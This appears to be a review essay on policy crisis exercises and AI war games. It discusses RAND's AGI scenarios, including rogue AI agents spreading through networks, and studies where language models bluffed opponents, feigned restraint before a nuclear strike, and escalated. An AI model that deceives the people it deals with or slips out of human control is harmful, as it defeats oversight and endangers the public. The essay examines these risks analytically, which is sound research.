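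The AI version has two turns, which correspond to the first two steps, and only sometimes includes the third, which RAND now calls a backcast. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest description. Players act as members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group within the National Security Council, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser who has called the meeting. A player assigned to the Treasury represents its interests but doesn't have to imitate any real Treasury secretary. An expert briefs the group at the start of each turn and answers questions. The players then discuss courses of action that their imaginary staffs have drawn up, and recommend what the president should do.

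RAND writes both turns in advance, so the players' advice in the first turn doesn't change what happens in the second. Under NATO's definition, this is a tabletop exercise but not a war game, although RAND's website calls the sessions games.

### Robot Insurgency, turn by turn

Robot Insurgency opens after a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and other countries report similar attacks. The intelligence agencies don't know who is responsible. The players must discuss whom to suspect, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

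The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also discourage China from moving in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If an AI agent had gone rogue, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agent could spread. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so players in all four runs asked for a faster way to identify the attacker.

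Players also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered. Shutting down vulnerable machines was difficult because players didn't know which ones were most at risk or whether the government had any means of turning them off. Private companies would have to help, including foreign ones, because the United States imports many of its robots.

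The second turn takes place a week later. The intelligence agencies have traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents, which have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals. Players in every run wanted to attack them but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wished that Washington and Beijing had already set up a private channel for discussing such a threat. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the phone and data networks that any joint response would rely on. In the two groups that discussed the public's role, some players thought that citizens might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that they would wreck equipment needed for the country's recovery.

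The exercise comes closest to a debrief at the end, when the facilitator asks the players to reconsider their first-turn advice. A group that had recommended mobilising against China would learn that it had blamed the wrong party, but it would not face the war it might have started. Players who had suspected an AI would feel vindicated, although they had been guessing too. As in the classroom exercise on Petrov's false alarm, the facilitator would need to ask what evidence players had at the time.

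### Who the players were

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The 50 players included 33 analysts from RAND and other research organisations, 15 of them junior.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US officials | 2 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 17 |
| Analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 12 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 33 |

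Only the fourth run was fully an exercise for officials. Some of the 17 officials were very senior, including former deputy secretaries, but Smith and colleagues do not distinguish current officials from former ones.

Smith and colleagues wanted a broad mix of players because the effects of AGI are so uncertain that people with different backgrounds might notice different problems. That is a good reason to include analysts in a search for ideas, but including them makes the results less informative about what officials would do. Smith and colleagues could have compared the two groups using the third and fourth runs, since one had eleven analysts and a single official and the other had only officials. They combined the findings of all four runs instead, so readers can't tell whether the officials gave different advice.

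The finding about blame is also largely a result of the script, which withholds the attacker's identity and has players discuss it, so it is unsurprising that the four groups wanted to know who had attacked them. The players also had a hint that a real cabinet would lack, since they knew the exercise was about AGI. The discussions do show clearly how the possible responses conflict. A government that prepared one plan for "a massive cyberattack" could make things worse by using it against a different attacker from the one it had planned for.

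### Two Moonshots, Viral Uplift and a European version

RAND calls the series Infinite Potential. In an autumn 2025 post, RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. If each session lasted two hours, that would be about 700 seats, or 13 to 14 players per session. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which runs the exercises, now gives the total as "hundreds".

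*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario about competition with China. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs, with 119 players, of a scenario about a virus created with AI. Girven also promised a report on the Cyber Surprise scenario.

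RAND Europe has taken the method abroad, working with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe three sessions, in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model funded by the players' government, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks.

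| Scenario | The crisis | What the players' advice turned on | What they wanted to have ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | A deadly cyberattack, which turns out to be the work of rogue AI agents | Who was responsible | Rapid analysis of AI systems, backups for infrastructure, a response plan |
| Two Moonshots | China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, then an American company claims to have built it and asks for government support | Whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and how dangerous AGI itself would be | The ability to check technical claims, and a framework for working with AI companies |
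| Viral Uplift | A virus created with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons | Whether AI transforms biological weapons or only makes them easier to build, and whether to restrict AI models or pursue particular groups | Above all, better disease surveillance and early warning |
| FlowGPT | Criminals exploit a state-backed model, then a rival with few safeguards appears that anyone can download | When the attacks became a national crisis, and whether to act against a company the state had funded | Agreed thresholds for a crisis, and independent testing of AI models |

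In three of these scenarios, the players' governments couldn't judge an AI system without help from the private sector. In Two Moonshots, players had to decide whether to believe a company's claim to have built AGI, and in the European sessions they had only the developer's assessment of how risky its model was. In Robot Insurgency, many players noted that the people who best understand AI work for private companies. RAND wrote all three scripts, so they are not independent evidence of this weakness, but officials from several countries recognised it.

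Players' attitudes to China varied with the scenario. In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, players in every run wanted Chinese cooperation because the rogue agents threatened both countries. In Two Moonshots, players disagreed. Those most worried about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China. An official who played only one of these scenarios might leave with a firm opinion about China that depended heavily on which one it was. Playing both would be a simple remedy and would take only four hours in total.

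The European exercise seems the best designed for teaching that some AI policies work only while one company controls the dangerous model. In the first turn, a single company does control it, so the government can put pressure on that company. In the second, criminals can download an equally capable model and run it themselves, and the pressure no longer works. Players make a plan and then see which parts of it relied on one company being in control. This is a useful lesson about AI policy, and an evaluator could easily test whether players had understood it.

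### How the format shapes the findings

During play, notetakers record the key issues players are trying to judge, the capabilities they wish they had, and the plans or "playbooks" they want ready. They also write down needs that players only imply. RAND analysts then review the notes and compile a report.

This procedure will nearly always produce a list of needs. The players asked for shutdown mechanisms, backup systems for finance, food and health care, secure communications, and a way to counterattack a rogue AI. All of these would be useful, but a finance ministry would want to know which to buy first, and Smith and colleagues describe no step that required players to estimate costs or give up one request for another. Players in Viral Uplift went a little further and put biological surveillance and early warning at the top of their list.

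An exercise's findings can also include ideas that the organisers supplied. In the 1995 exercise, RAND introduced the idea of a "minimum essential information infrastructure", the smallest set of systems and rules that would keep the country running during a cyberattack. Players found it very attractive, though they weren't sure how to achieve it, and Molander and colleagues then recommended that the government study it. The players' approval was still useful to know about, even though they hadn't proposed the idea themselves.

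The AI exercises carry the same risk, because players discuss courses of action that RAND has written for their imaginary staffs. Weiner's launch survey showed how much a list of options can matter, and a committee with two hours and no preparation may rely on such a list even more. Millot and colleagues rejected a questionnaire partly because its wording would influence the answers. Ready-made options have a similar weakness, though players can object to them or propose their own.

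The facilitator has less power here than in Intelligence Rising, with no dice to interpret or moves to rule on, because RAND has already decided what happens next. But the facilitator still chooses which comments to follow up, and time is short. Even without briefings, twelve players sharing two hours would have ten minutes each. The facilitator's questions may explain why one group talks about the public's reaction and another never mentions it, as happened in Robot Insurgency.

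The wording may be another reason, because RAND changed it between runs. Smith and colleagues say in a footnote that they made "small changes" to the scenario and the courses of action to sharpen the discussion as they gained experience. Such changes are sensible if the aim is a better conversation, but they make the four runs harder to compare, and Smith and colleagues do not list them. The 1995 exercise also changed from one session to the next.

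RAND plans larger changes for future runs, such as letting players identify the attacker quickly or asking them to criticise a finished playbook. It could learn more by randomly assigning groups to play with or without a change, as SIGNAL's designers did with nuclear weapons. If groups that could identify the attacker still argued for an hour about how to respond, faster identification might be less valuable than players in the first four runs believed.

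#### Why RAND keeps it short

RAND has good reasons for accepting these limits. Smith and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises, because its effects are too uncertain for the government to legislate for them all in advance, so they want to hear from many kinds of people about many possible crises. A two-hour exercise with no reading can be repeated often, and senior people are much more likely to attend it than the month-long game that RAND's social scientists ran in 1956.

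Players have little time to learn anything complicated. The original method always ended with the "day before", when players turned a frightening story into policies that somebody could adopt now. The AI series makes this step optional, which seems strange for an exercise about preparedness. If time is short, it might be better to shorten the crisis slightly.

### Whether playing prepares officials

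RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* presents the exercises as a way to prepare policymakers and help them "refine their crisis-response decisionmaking". Girven writes that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness", and that the sessions are revealing how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up.

Smith and colleagues report no measure of what players learned. They did not test players' knowledge before and after play, ask them to rate their own learning, or follow up with them in their jobs. RAND's summaries of the Two Moonshots, Viral Uplift and European reports describe what players discussed and recommended, but mention no measure of learning. None of these accounts explains how to score the quality of a decision. RAND has not published even the first of the four levels of evidence, the players' reactions.

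Smith and colleagues cite Parson's 1996 chapter to support using games to explore problems that nobody yet understands well. Parson was much more doubtful about using games to teach decision-makers. The exercises fit his argument rather well, since they have produced a long list of questions for RAND to study but no evidence that the players were better prepared.

The 1995 cyber exercises come closest to a finding about the players themselves. In the great majority of groups, opinion of the threat appeared to shift during play towards the graver end of Molander and colleagues' scale, which ran from "not a problem" to "couldn't be worse". This was an informal observation, with no individual scores. The designers also admitted that they had deliberately packed the most serious threats they could find into one short period. Players who spent a day on that scenario would probably have become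 more worried whether or not the real danger was that serious.

Robot Insurgency could have the same effect. Smith and colleagues say it is unclear how a loss of control over AI might happen, but they focused on it because the damage could be so great.

Exercises can also prepare a government without teaching the players much, if officials read the report and fix the problems it lists. General Grierson's 1905 game worked partly this way. In its accounts of the AI exercises, RAND does not name any plan or capability that a government has adopted because of them. But the first two reports came out only in October 2025, and governments move slowly.

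Players who used this method in 1995 worried that the United States might not know who was attacking its computers, and they liked the idea of a core of systems that would survive an attack. Thirty years later, the players in Robot Insurgency asked for better attribution and for backups for critical infrastructure. The similarity gives some reason for caution, since it suggests that identifying a need in an exercise is much easier than meeting it. The threat has changed a lot in the meantime, though, so this doesn't prove that nobody acted on the earlier advice.

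The exercises still seem likely to benefit the players. A Treasury official who had never thought about rogue AI will at least have spent two hours considering what her department would do, and will have met people from other agencies whom she might need to call. Players who assumed the government could simply switch off infected machines will have heard why it might not be able to.

RAND could test whether playing makes any difference. It could randomly choose half of the officials who want to take part to play now and have the rest wait six months. Then both halves would face a new scenario in separate groups and write the kind of memo to the president that RAND used in 1993. Experts who didn't know which groups had played before could judge whether the memos considered more than one possible attacker, kept options open and asked for the right information. RAND has already run hundreds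 of sessions, so this would take only a small fraction of its usual effort.

### Exercises inside AI companies

AI companies also hold exercises, which appear to be partly about how to respond to governments. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported for Axios in October that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately gaming out a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. The event they considered most likely was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water, which is close to the first turn of Robot Insurgency. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through "a range of potential scenarios" in preparedness exercises and said it did not treat these as inevitable, but it did not mention a revolt. Anthropic declined to comment. According to Curi, the planners assumed that Democrats in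 Congress would move quickly to shut AI down, and they focused mainly on educating members of Congress before that happened. The companies have an interest in what those members learn. Curi does not describe the format of the exercises or who plays the public and Congress, and a team of only AI executives might find it hard to imagine how angry either would be.

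## Language models as players and umpires

An AI company that rehearses its response to a public revolt needs people to play the public and Congress. If nobody suitable is free, a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could play those parts. A model can also run a session when there is no trained facilitator, or play one scenario hundreds of times overnight. In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) gives similar reasons for having a model play Russia, noting that human experts on an adversary are expensive, hard to find and biased in their own ways.

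Language models can do three jobs in a war game. A player decides what a government or company attempts, an adjudicator decides whether it works, and a storyteller writes the scenario and the events that no player ordered. A bad adjudicator does the most harm to a student's learning. If the model rules that a naval blockade ended a war in two days, the student learns something false about blockades. A student who beats a foolish opponent may still have practised making decisions, and an implausible storm in the story does little harm to what the student learns.

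### Snow Globe

Snow Globe can do all three jobs. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that works with the CIA, built it for games in which players can attempt anything they can describe. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, explain that the software keeps a running record of the game, sends it to each player with a description of that player's character, and prompts the player for a response. If the player is a team, every member answers and a leader combines the answers.

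A part of the software called control then receives all the plans, with an instruction to combine them into an account of the next month. Hogan and Brennen found that adding "Include unexpected consequences" to that instruction was enough to produce events that nobody had planned. In the 1950s, RAND's social scientists needed a separate group of people to produce such events. A human can take over any role, including control.

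Language models can run games quickly. Snow Globe finished a tabletop exercise about an AI failure in under a minute, while a small group of people might need twenty minutes or more. Hogan and Brennen also ran a border crisis between two invented countries 60 times. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 games between two doves, 4 of 20 between a dove and a hawk, and 14 of 20 between two hawks. They take this as a sign that leaders' personalities affected the outcome. However, the hawks had instructions to pursue their goal even if it meant starting a war, so the test mainly shows that the model followed instructions.

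#### The game with the CIA

*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the CIA and In-Q-Tel began with a small play-test. Participants treated the AI like a search engine and asked about current events. The small model, which ran on In-Q-Tel's own equipment, often couldn't answer, and some participants became frustrated. For the first full game, in April 2025, the organisers switched to the larger GPT-4o and handed out a guide with sample prompts.

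Six players each chose an AI assistant from a set of six characters, including a pacifist, an aggressor and a tactician focused on immediate problems. The players then worked with one another and their assistants on a response to a geopolitical crisis. They used the assistants to understand the situation, look up facts, compare options and draft recommendations.

In a survey afterwards, players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average. Three-quarters said the assistant had helped them or their team achieve their goals, and three-quarters said it had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Probably only four of the six players answered, since three-quarters of six isn't a whole number.

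Everyone who answered agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate", but this is weak evidence that it was. The countries in the scenario had fictional names, and the assistants mixed invented details about them with facts about the real world. Brennan and colleagues consider such invention a benefit in a war game, because a model can't discuss an imaginary country without it. The drawback for students is that nothing marks which details are invented. Only one player, who had far more experience writing prompts than the others, asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning.

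The game was meant to show how intelligence officers might work with AI, and the organisers learned, among other useful things, that people dislike long answers. They report no test of whether the players understood the crisis better afterwards.

### An AI game master for one player

A small group that met in India in the summer of 2025 built a free online simulation for people who would never be invited to such a game. A single player takes a role in an election crisis driven by misinformation and has to pursue secret objectives with limited resources while keeping the public's trust. An AI game master writes the story, plays all the other characters and decides the results of the player's actions.

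The simulation's makers say it teaches players to see how one action affects a whole system, and to use their judgement when time is short and the ethics are unclear. These are reasonable aims, but the makers have published no evidence that players achieve them. They also built the simulation because they think real crises often go badly when governments, companies and other groups fail to coordinate. A person playing alone can't practise coordinating with other people. The makers raise this problem themselves, and also ask whether it is responsible to let an AI do the scoring. They suggest combining the digital version with in-person exercises, which would help with both problems.

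### Payne's nuclear crisis simulation

A teacher who has students play against a model needs to know how it tends to play. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models lead rival nuclear powers through a crisis: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included a threatened alliance, a contest over resources and fear of a first strike.

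In every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, described in words without numbers to rank them. To represent accidents, the software occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and notified only the side whose action it had changed.

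| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened strategic nuclear strikes, or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Won against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Won against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The percentages come from small numbers. Each model led a country 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 12 of those 14, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in nine. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

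GPT-5.2's change in behavior under a deadline is harder to dismiss. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. Payne cautions that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated its already extreme choice to the most extreme one. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn.

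The models also bluffed. At low stakes, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but once a crisis approached nuclear use, it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear attack on the last. Payne's summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), quotes Claude's written explanation that one sudden strike "exploits that miscalculation" by an opponent expecting restraint. Players chose a signal and an action separately, which strongly encouraged bluffing, though Payne calls the deception spontaneous.

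No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. When one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions harder for models to learn than escalation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game's design may also have discouraged concessions, since every game ended with a winner and giving ground presumably brought a model closer to losing.

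A student who played against these models would get good practice at comparing what a rival announces with what it does. They might also conclude that nuclear powers never back down, though Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba in 1962. A student who played against GPT-5.2 without a deadline would learn almost the opposite, that it is safe to keep pushing. A teacher would have to correct either impression in the debrief.

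The models' rate of nuclear use doesn't show that they are more warlike than people. SIGNAL's human players, who were also competing to win, used nuclear weapons in 73 per cent of their games. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) points out that Payne's scenarios were extreme and often had a regime facing a first strike or annihilation.

### Whether escalation comes from the model or the game

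In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Schneider and several co-authors (2024) had also found that all five models they tested escalated, and that the escalation was hard to predict. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, and given the earlier findings, they were surprised by how calm the game was.

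League and Dawson tried three versions of their experiment, which War on the Rocks published in September 2026. In the first, both sides set their own aims, and they staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The researchers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides backed away again, without staging demonstrations. Finally, Red received an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, and League and Dawson report that this led to nuclear launches.

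One explanation, from Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, is that models learn from text that covers deterrence theory and coercion much more than how crises calm down. League and Dawson's results suggest that the game's objectives matter more, though they admit that they ran each version too few times to confirm this. Their players also described moves freely, while Payne's picked from a menu, and League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered. Organisers could find out by running four versions (with or without an objective, and with or without a menu) many times each on several models, which would be far cheaper than using human players.

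A larger experiment suggests that whether a game ends in war depends on both the model and the rules. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports 320 games, 20 for each combination of four models and four sets of rules. Under the basic rules, 65 per cent of games ended in war. Adding more states raised this to 81 per cent, and telling the models that the game would last exactly ten periods raised it to 100 per cent. The models also differed under the same rules. GPT-5 went to war in 96 per cent of its games overall, while the most peaceful model did so in 30 per cent even with the extra states.

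In Wolfe's study, fifteen military representatives from twelve NATO countries played five turns against ChatGPT, which played Russia, in November 2025. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in waters where Norway has exclusive economic rights. ChatGPT blocked inspectors with armed coast guard ships, cut oil exports and staged media footage, but never made a nuclear threat. Specialists on Russia thought it was too logical and measured. Wolfe thinks one likely reason is that its instructions included a penalty for escalation.

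The opponent's aggression may therefore depend on a sentence in the teacher's prompt. A teacher who writes "win the dispute" and announces that the fifth turn is the last shouldn't present the resulting war as evidence of how states behave. A good lesson about games would be to give Red an objective for only half the class, then have the two halves compare their conclusions about Red's character.

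A language model won't give every student the same opponent, even with the same prompt. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, changed what models decided. That variety is useful for practice, but it makes avoiding a war an unfair basis for grading students.

### Five failure modes

*Position* (Matlin, 2026), co-authored by Riedl, argues that no war game using language models should inform policy or crisis response without a safety case, meaning evidence, which others can check, that this use is safe. It warns that the model's words can determine "both what an actor attempts and what becomes simulated reality". The paper names five failure modes. It is about real decisions, where mistakes do far more harm than in a lesson, but each failure could also mislead a class.

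Decision laundering gives a choice unwarranted authority. Students playing a cabinet who can't agree on whether to blockade a port might ask their AI assistant, copy down the answer and defend it in the debrief as what the AI recommended. They would then miss the practice in making decisions that they came for.

Adjudication opacity means that nobody can tell why a result came about. If a blockade fails and a student asks why, the model can give a fluent reason, but it may give a different one to the next student who asks.

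Role collapse happens when a model stops playing its part. A model cast as a hardline general might start giving the balanced advice of a helpful assistant, so the student never has to confront a hardliner. Brennan and colleagues saw something like this in testing. Their smaller model kept favouring negotiation even when its character shouldn't have.

A model acting as umpire can also escalate a crisis without any player choosing to. For example, a student might send a patrol boat to watch the port, and the model might write that the boat opened fire the next day. The student would then be blamed for a war that the model started. Hogan and Brennen list invented player plans among the most common faults they saw when Snow Globe adjudicated badly. Asking the model for unexpected consequences might well make this worse in a military crisis.

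The last failure is a lack of strategic imagination. If a student proposes that a neutral navy inspect ships entering the port, the model may treat this as a routine diplomatic message and return to the kind of standoff that is common in its training data. Payne's models were similarly narrow and never tried even a token concession. But most players who answered the Snow Globe survey said the AI had suggested something new to them, so a model may still suggest options that a less imaginative student would miss.

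A human who checks each result before the class hears it would catch some of these failures, but a quick check may not be enough. In Wolfe's game, a supervisor looked for obvious errors, but the AI still offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. It also declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" under a maritime safety convention that does not provide for one, an error the Latvian attaché noticed.

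Wolfe counts that zone as an inaccuracy in one part of the report and as a success in another, because it forced the allies to argue about how to answer a false legal claim. It could be either, since real governments do invent legal claims. A first-year student would probably not know that the claim was false, let alone whether Russia was bluffing or the model had made a mistake.

### What models miss about people

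In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that language models will ever run a matrix game as well as an expert. In a matrix game, players argue for why their actions should succeed and others argue against them. Cohen mainly objects that models can't capture "how weird people are". Human players arrive with grudges against the facilitator and preferences for certain teammates, and they forget things in patterns that nobody fully understands. They also treat the survival of their side as the real aim, while a model works towards whatever goal it is given.

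Wolfe's specialists made a similar complaint about the AI's Russia, which never behaved as though it had been humiliated. Anger also affected the players in Proud Prophet, so a game without it would leave out something important. Designers can imitate some of this with a crude kind of grudge. In Payne's simulation, old moves gradually faded from the models' memory while serious betrayals stayed, though nobody has shown that this resembles how leaders remember.

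Cohen also thinks models are poor players because they may break the rules to finish a task, but the cadets in Frank's study exploited the rules to win too. A grudge against the facilitator seems more likely to spoil a lesson than to improve it.

Cohen is writing about professional games meant to model human decisions. A practice opponent doesn't have to model them accurately. A student could practise writing clear orders, noticing missing information and deciding before time runs out against a model that is nothing like a Russian general, though she wouldn't learn to read a real opponent. In an ordinary exercise, perhaps two students in a class of thirty get to play president, but with a model every student could play the role several times. Even some of Wolfe's NATO players, who had decades of experience, said the speed of the AI's replies kept them under pressure.

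The US Army War College (2026) is developing a war game in which language models supply detailed scenarios so that students can practice planning campaigns repeatedly. *Designing A Generative AI Platform For Tactical Training Of Junior Officers* compares such practice to repeating a hard level in a video game until the right moves become automatic. The comparison works best for tasks that have right moves, such as checking a flank, which a junior officer can learn to do every time. A student who replays a nuclear crisis against the same model may only learn how to exploit that model's weaknesses.

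As a precaution, teachers can first train students to challenge the AI. Small Wars Journal describes a course that spent two hours teaching students how to write precise prompts and when to override the model. Teachers could also plant a false ruling in the game and see who objects.

#### Evidence on learning

There is very little evidence that anyone learns about crises from these systems. The Snow Globe survey measured reactions, probably from four people. Wolfe's game was not a training event and did not test the players. Payne's simulation and League and Dawson's experiment had no human players, so they can't show what a student would learn.

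A teacher could run a useful trial cheaply by randomly assigning students to three practice games against a model, three against classmates, or three sessions reading transcripts of other people's games. A few weeks later, all of them would play a new crisis against people they hadn't met and explain in writing what they thought the other side wanted. Markers who didn't know how each student had practised could compare those explanations with the opponents' actual aims. If the students who had practised against the model gave clear orders but kept misjudging their human opponents, Cohen's point would matter to teachers too.

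## How the exercises compare, and what wider research says about them

The table compares fifteen of the exercises. The last column gives the highest level of published evidence about the players, out of four levels (reaction, learning, behaviour, results). The column leaves out what organisers learned by watching the players.

| Exercise | Main aim | Players | Length | How results are decided | Debrief | Highest evidence about players |
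|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT and Pentagon political games | Teaching, research | Officials, specialists | Several days | Control team | Yes | Learning, self-rated (MIT only) |
| Proud Prophet | Testing war plans | Senior US officials, officers | Two weeks | Unclear | After-action report | Results, claimed but disputed |
| Fallex 66 | Rehearsal | West German and NATO officials | 18 days | NATO's script | Unclear | None |
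| DEFCON experiment | Research on attitudes | Students | 60–75 minutes | Software | No, but some interviews | Learning (attitudes), random assignment |
| Nuclear Biscuit | Research, persuasion | Officials, experts, students | About 15 minutes | Script | Research interviews | Reaction, a few comments |
| The Officer's Dilemma | Teaching | Students | 30–45 minutes | Script | Short discussion | None |
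| Able Archer 83 | Teaching | Staff college students | One or more sessions | Card rules | Guided discussion | Learning, but no scores published |
| Princeton's missing warheads | Teaching | About 45 students | One day | Control cell | One hour | None beyond organisers' impressions |
| Georgia treaty conference | Teaching | Students | Seven classes | Players' votes | Written memo | Reaction |
| War at Sea | Teaching | Naval War College students | Six hours | Umpires | Yes | Learning (test), groups not random |
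| SIGNAL | Research | Public, mostly paid | About an hour | Software | No | None |
| Intelligence Rising | Teaching, exploring, persuasion | Many from AI | Four hours | Facilitator, dice | Yes | Reaction |
| AI 2027 exercise | Forecasting, teaching | AI researchers, staffers, journalists | Four hours | Facilitator | Unclear | Reaction |
| Age of Intelligence | Teaching | Thirty students and staff | Three hours | Facilitator, dice | Unclear | Learning, self-rated |
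| Day After AGI | Finding policy gaps | Officials, analysts | Two hours | Script | Brief review | None |

There is no solid evidence that players of any of these exercises acted differently at work afterwards. Only for DEFCON and War at Sea are there published results on learning that include a comparison group. DEFCON's players changed their attitudes about as much as people who read news articles, and War at Sea's players had spent six more hours than the comparison group on the battle the test covered.

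There is also less evidence for exercises with more senior players. A lecturer can require students to take a quiz, but few organisers would ask that of a former deputy secretary who has volunteered an afternoon. The best evidence from the AI exercises so far is players' opinions.

Only two of the exercises, DEFCON and SIGNAL, used random assignment. Both ran on software without a facilitator, and neither included a debrief, which most writers on educational games think is the most important part.

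### Meta-analyses of learning games

Because the exercises themselves have produced so few measurements, research on other games is the best guide to what they could achieve. Much of that research is about computer games that teach school subjects or job skills, so it applies only loosely to a nuclear crisis game.

In *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Instructional Effectiveness of Computer-Based Simulation Games*, Sitzmann (2011) combined the results of 65 studies covering 6,476 trainees. Trainees who used a game had 11 per cent higher factual knowledge than the comparison groups, 14 per cent higher skill-based knowledge and 9 per cent higher retention. In a summary for people who run training, Sitzmann (2010) gives the example of an ice cream chain whose staff practise scooping the right portions for virtual customers. Unlike that task, a decision about launching missiles usually has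 no correct answer.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Cognitive and Motivational Effects of Serious Games* (Wouters, van Nimwegen and colleagues, 2013) combined 39 studies with 5,547 participants. On average, players scored 0.29 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) above comparison groups. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that is about 3 points, enough to put the average player ahead of 61 per cent of the comparison group instead of 50 per cent.

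| Studies by Wouters and colleagues' categories | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All learning results | 0.29 | 0.17 to 0.42 |
| Game combined with other teaching | 0.41 | 0.23 to 0.59 |
| Game alone | 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.37 |
| Several sessions | 0.54 | 0.35 to 0.72 |
| One session | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.26 |
| Played in pairs or groups | 0.66 | 0.32 to 1.00 |
| Played individually | 0.22 | 0.09 to 0.36 |
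| Compared with lectures, slides or reading | 0.06 | −0.20 to 0.33 |
| Compared with exercises or other active work | 0.28 | 0.12 to 0.45 |
| Random assignment | 0.08 | −0.13 to 0.29 |
| No random assignment | 0.44 | 0.29 to 0.60 |

The confidence interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. When it includes zero, the game may have made no difference. The intervals for single sessions and for studies with random assignment both include zero. The single-session result weakens the case for war games, because most of the exercises above last one session.

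The smaller effect in randomized studies is slightly weaker evidence against games than it looks. Wouters and colleagues counted a study as not random if researchers assigned whole classes at random but reported individual students' scores, so the group with the larger effect includes some decent trials. Even so, studies in which students or teachers choose the game will often overstate its effect, since keen students tend to do better anyway.

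Single sessions may also do more good than an immediate test shows. People in nine of the one-session comparisons were tested twice, and the average effect was 0.14 straight after play and 0.40 later. However, two of the nine comparisons come from one small study whose players did much worse than the comparison group at first and much better afterwards. The increase is a reason to include a delayed test in future trials, but it doesn't establish that learning from games takes time to appear.

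All these averages could be too high if studies that found no benefit went unpublished. Sitzmann found strong evidence of this bias. Wouters and colleagues thought it unlikely in their own sample, because cancelling out their result would take 3,489 missing studies with an average effect of zero. But the ten comparisons they found outside peer-reviewed journals averaged slightly below zero, so the missing studies could well have worse results than that calculation assumes.

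Other meta-analyses have been largely inconclusive. *Digital Learning Games for Mathematics and Computer Science Education* cites an average effect of 0.37 across 17 studies of maths games, with individual results ranging from 0.13 to above 2. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Gamified Clinical Skill* reports an effect of 0.84 for serious games in nursing courses, from four studies with 135 students in total. For keyhole surgery, *Game-Based Learning and Gamification in Laparoscopic Skills Education* compared games with no training and found an effect of −0.04, with a confidence interval from −7.14 to 7.06, which is wide enough to include a large benefit, a large harm or no effect.

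#### Other teaching and the comparison group

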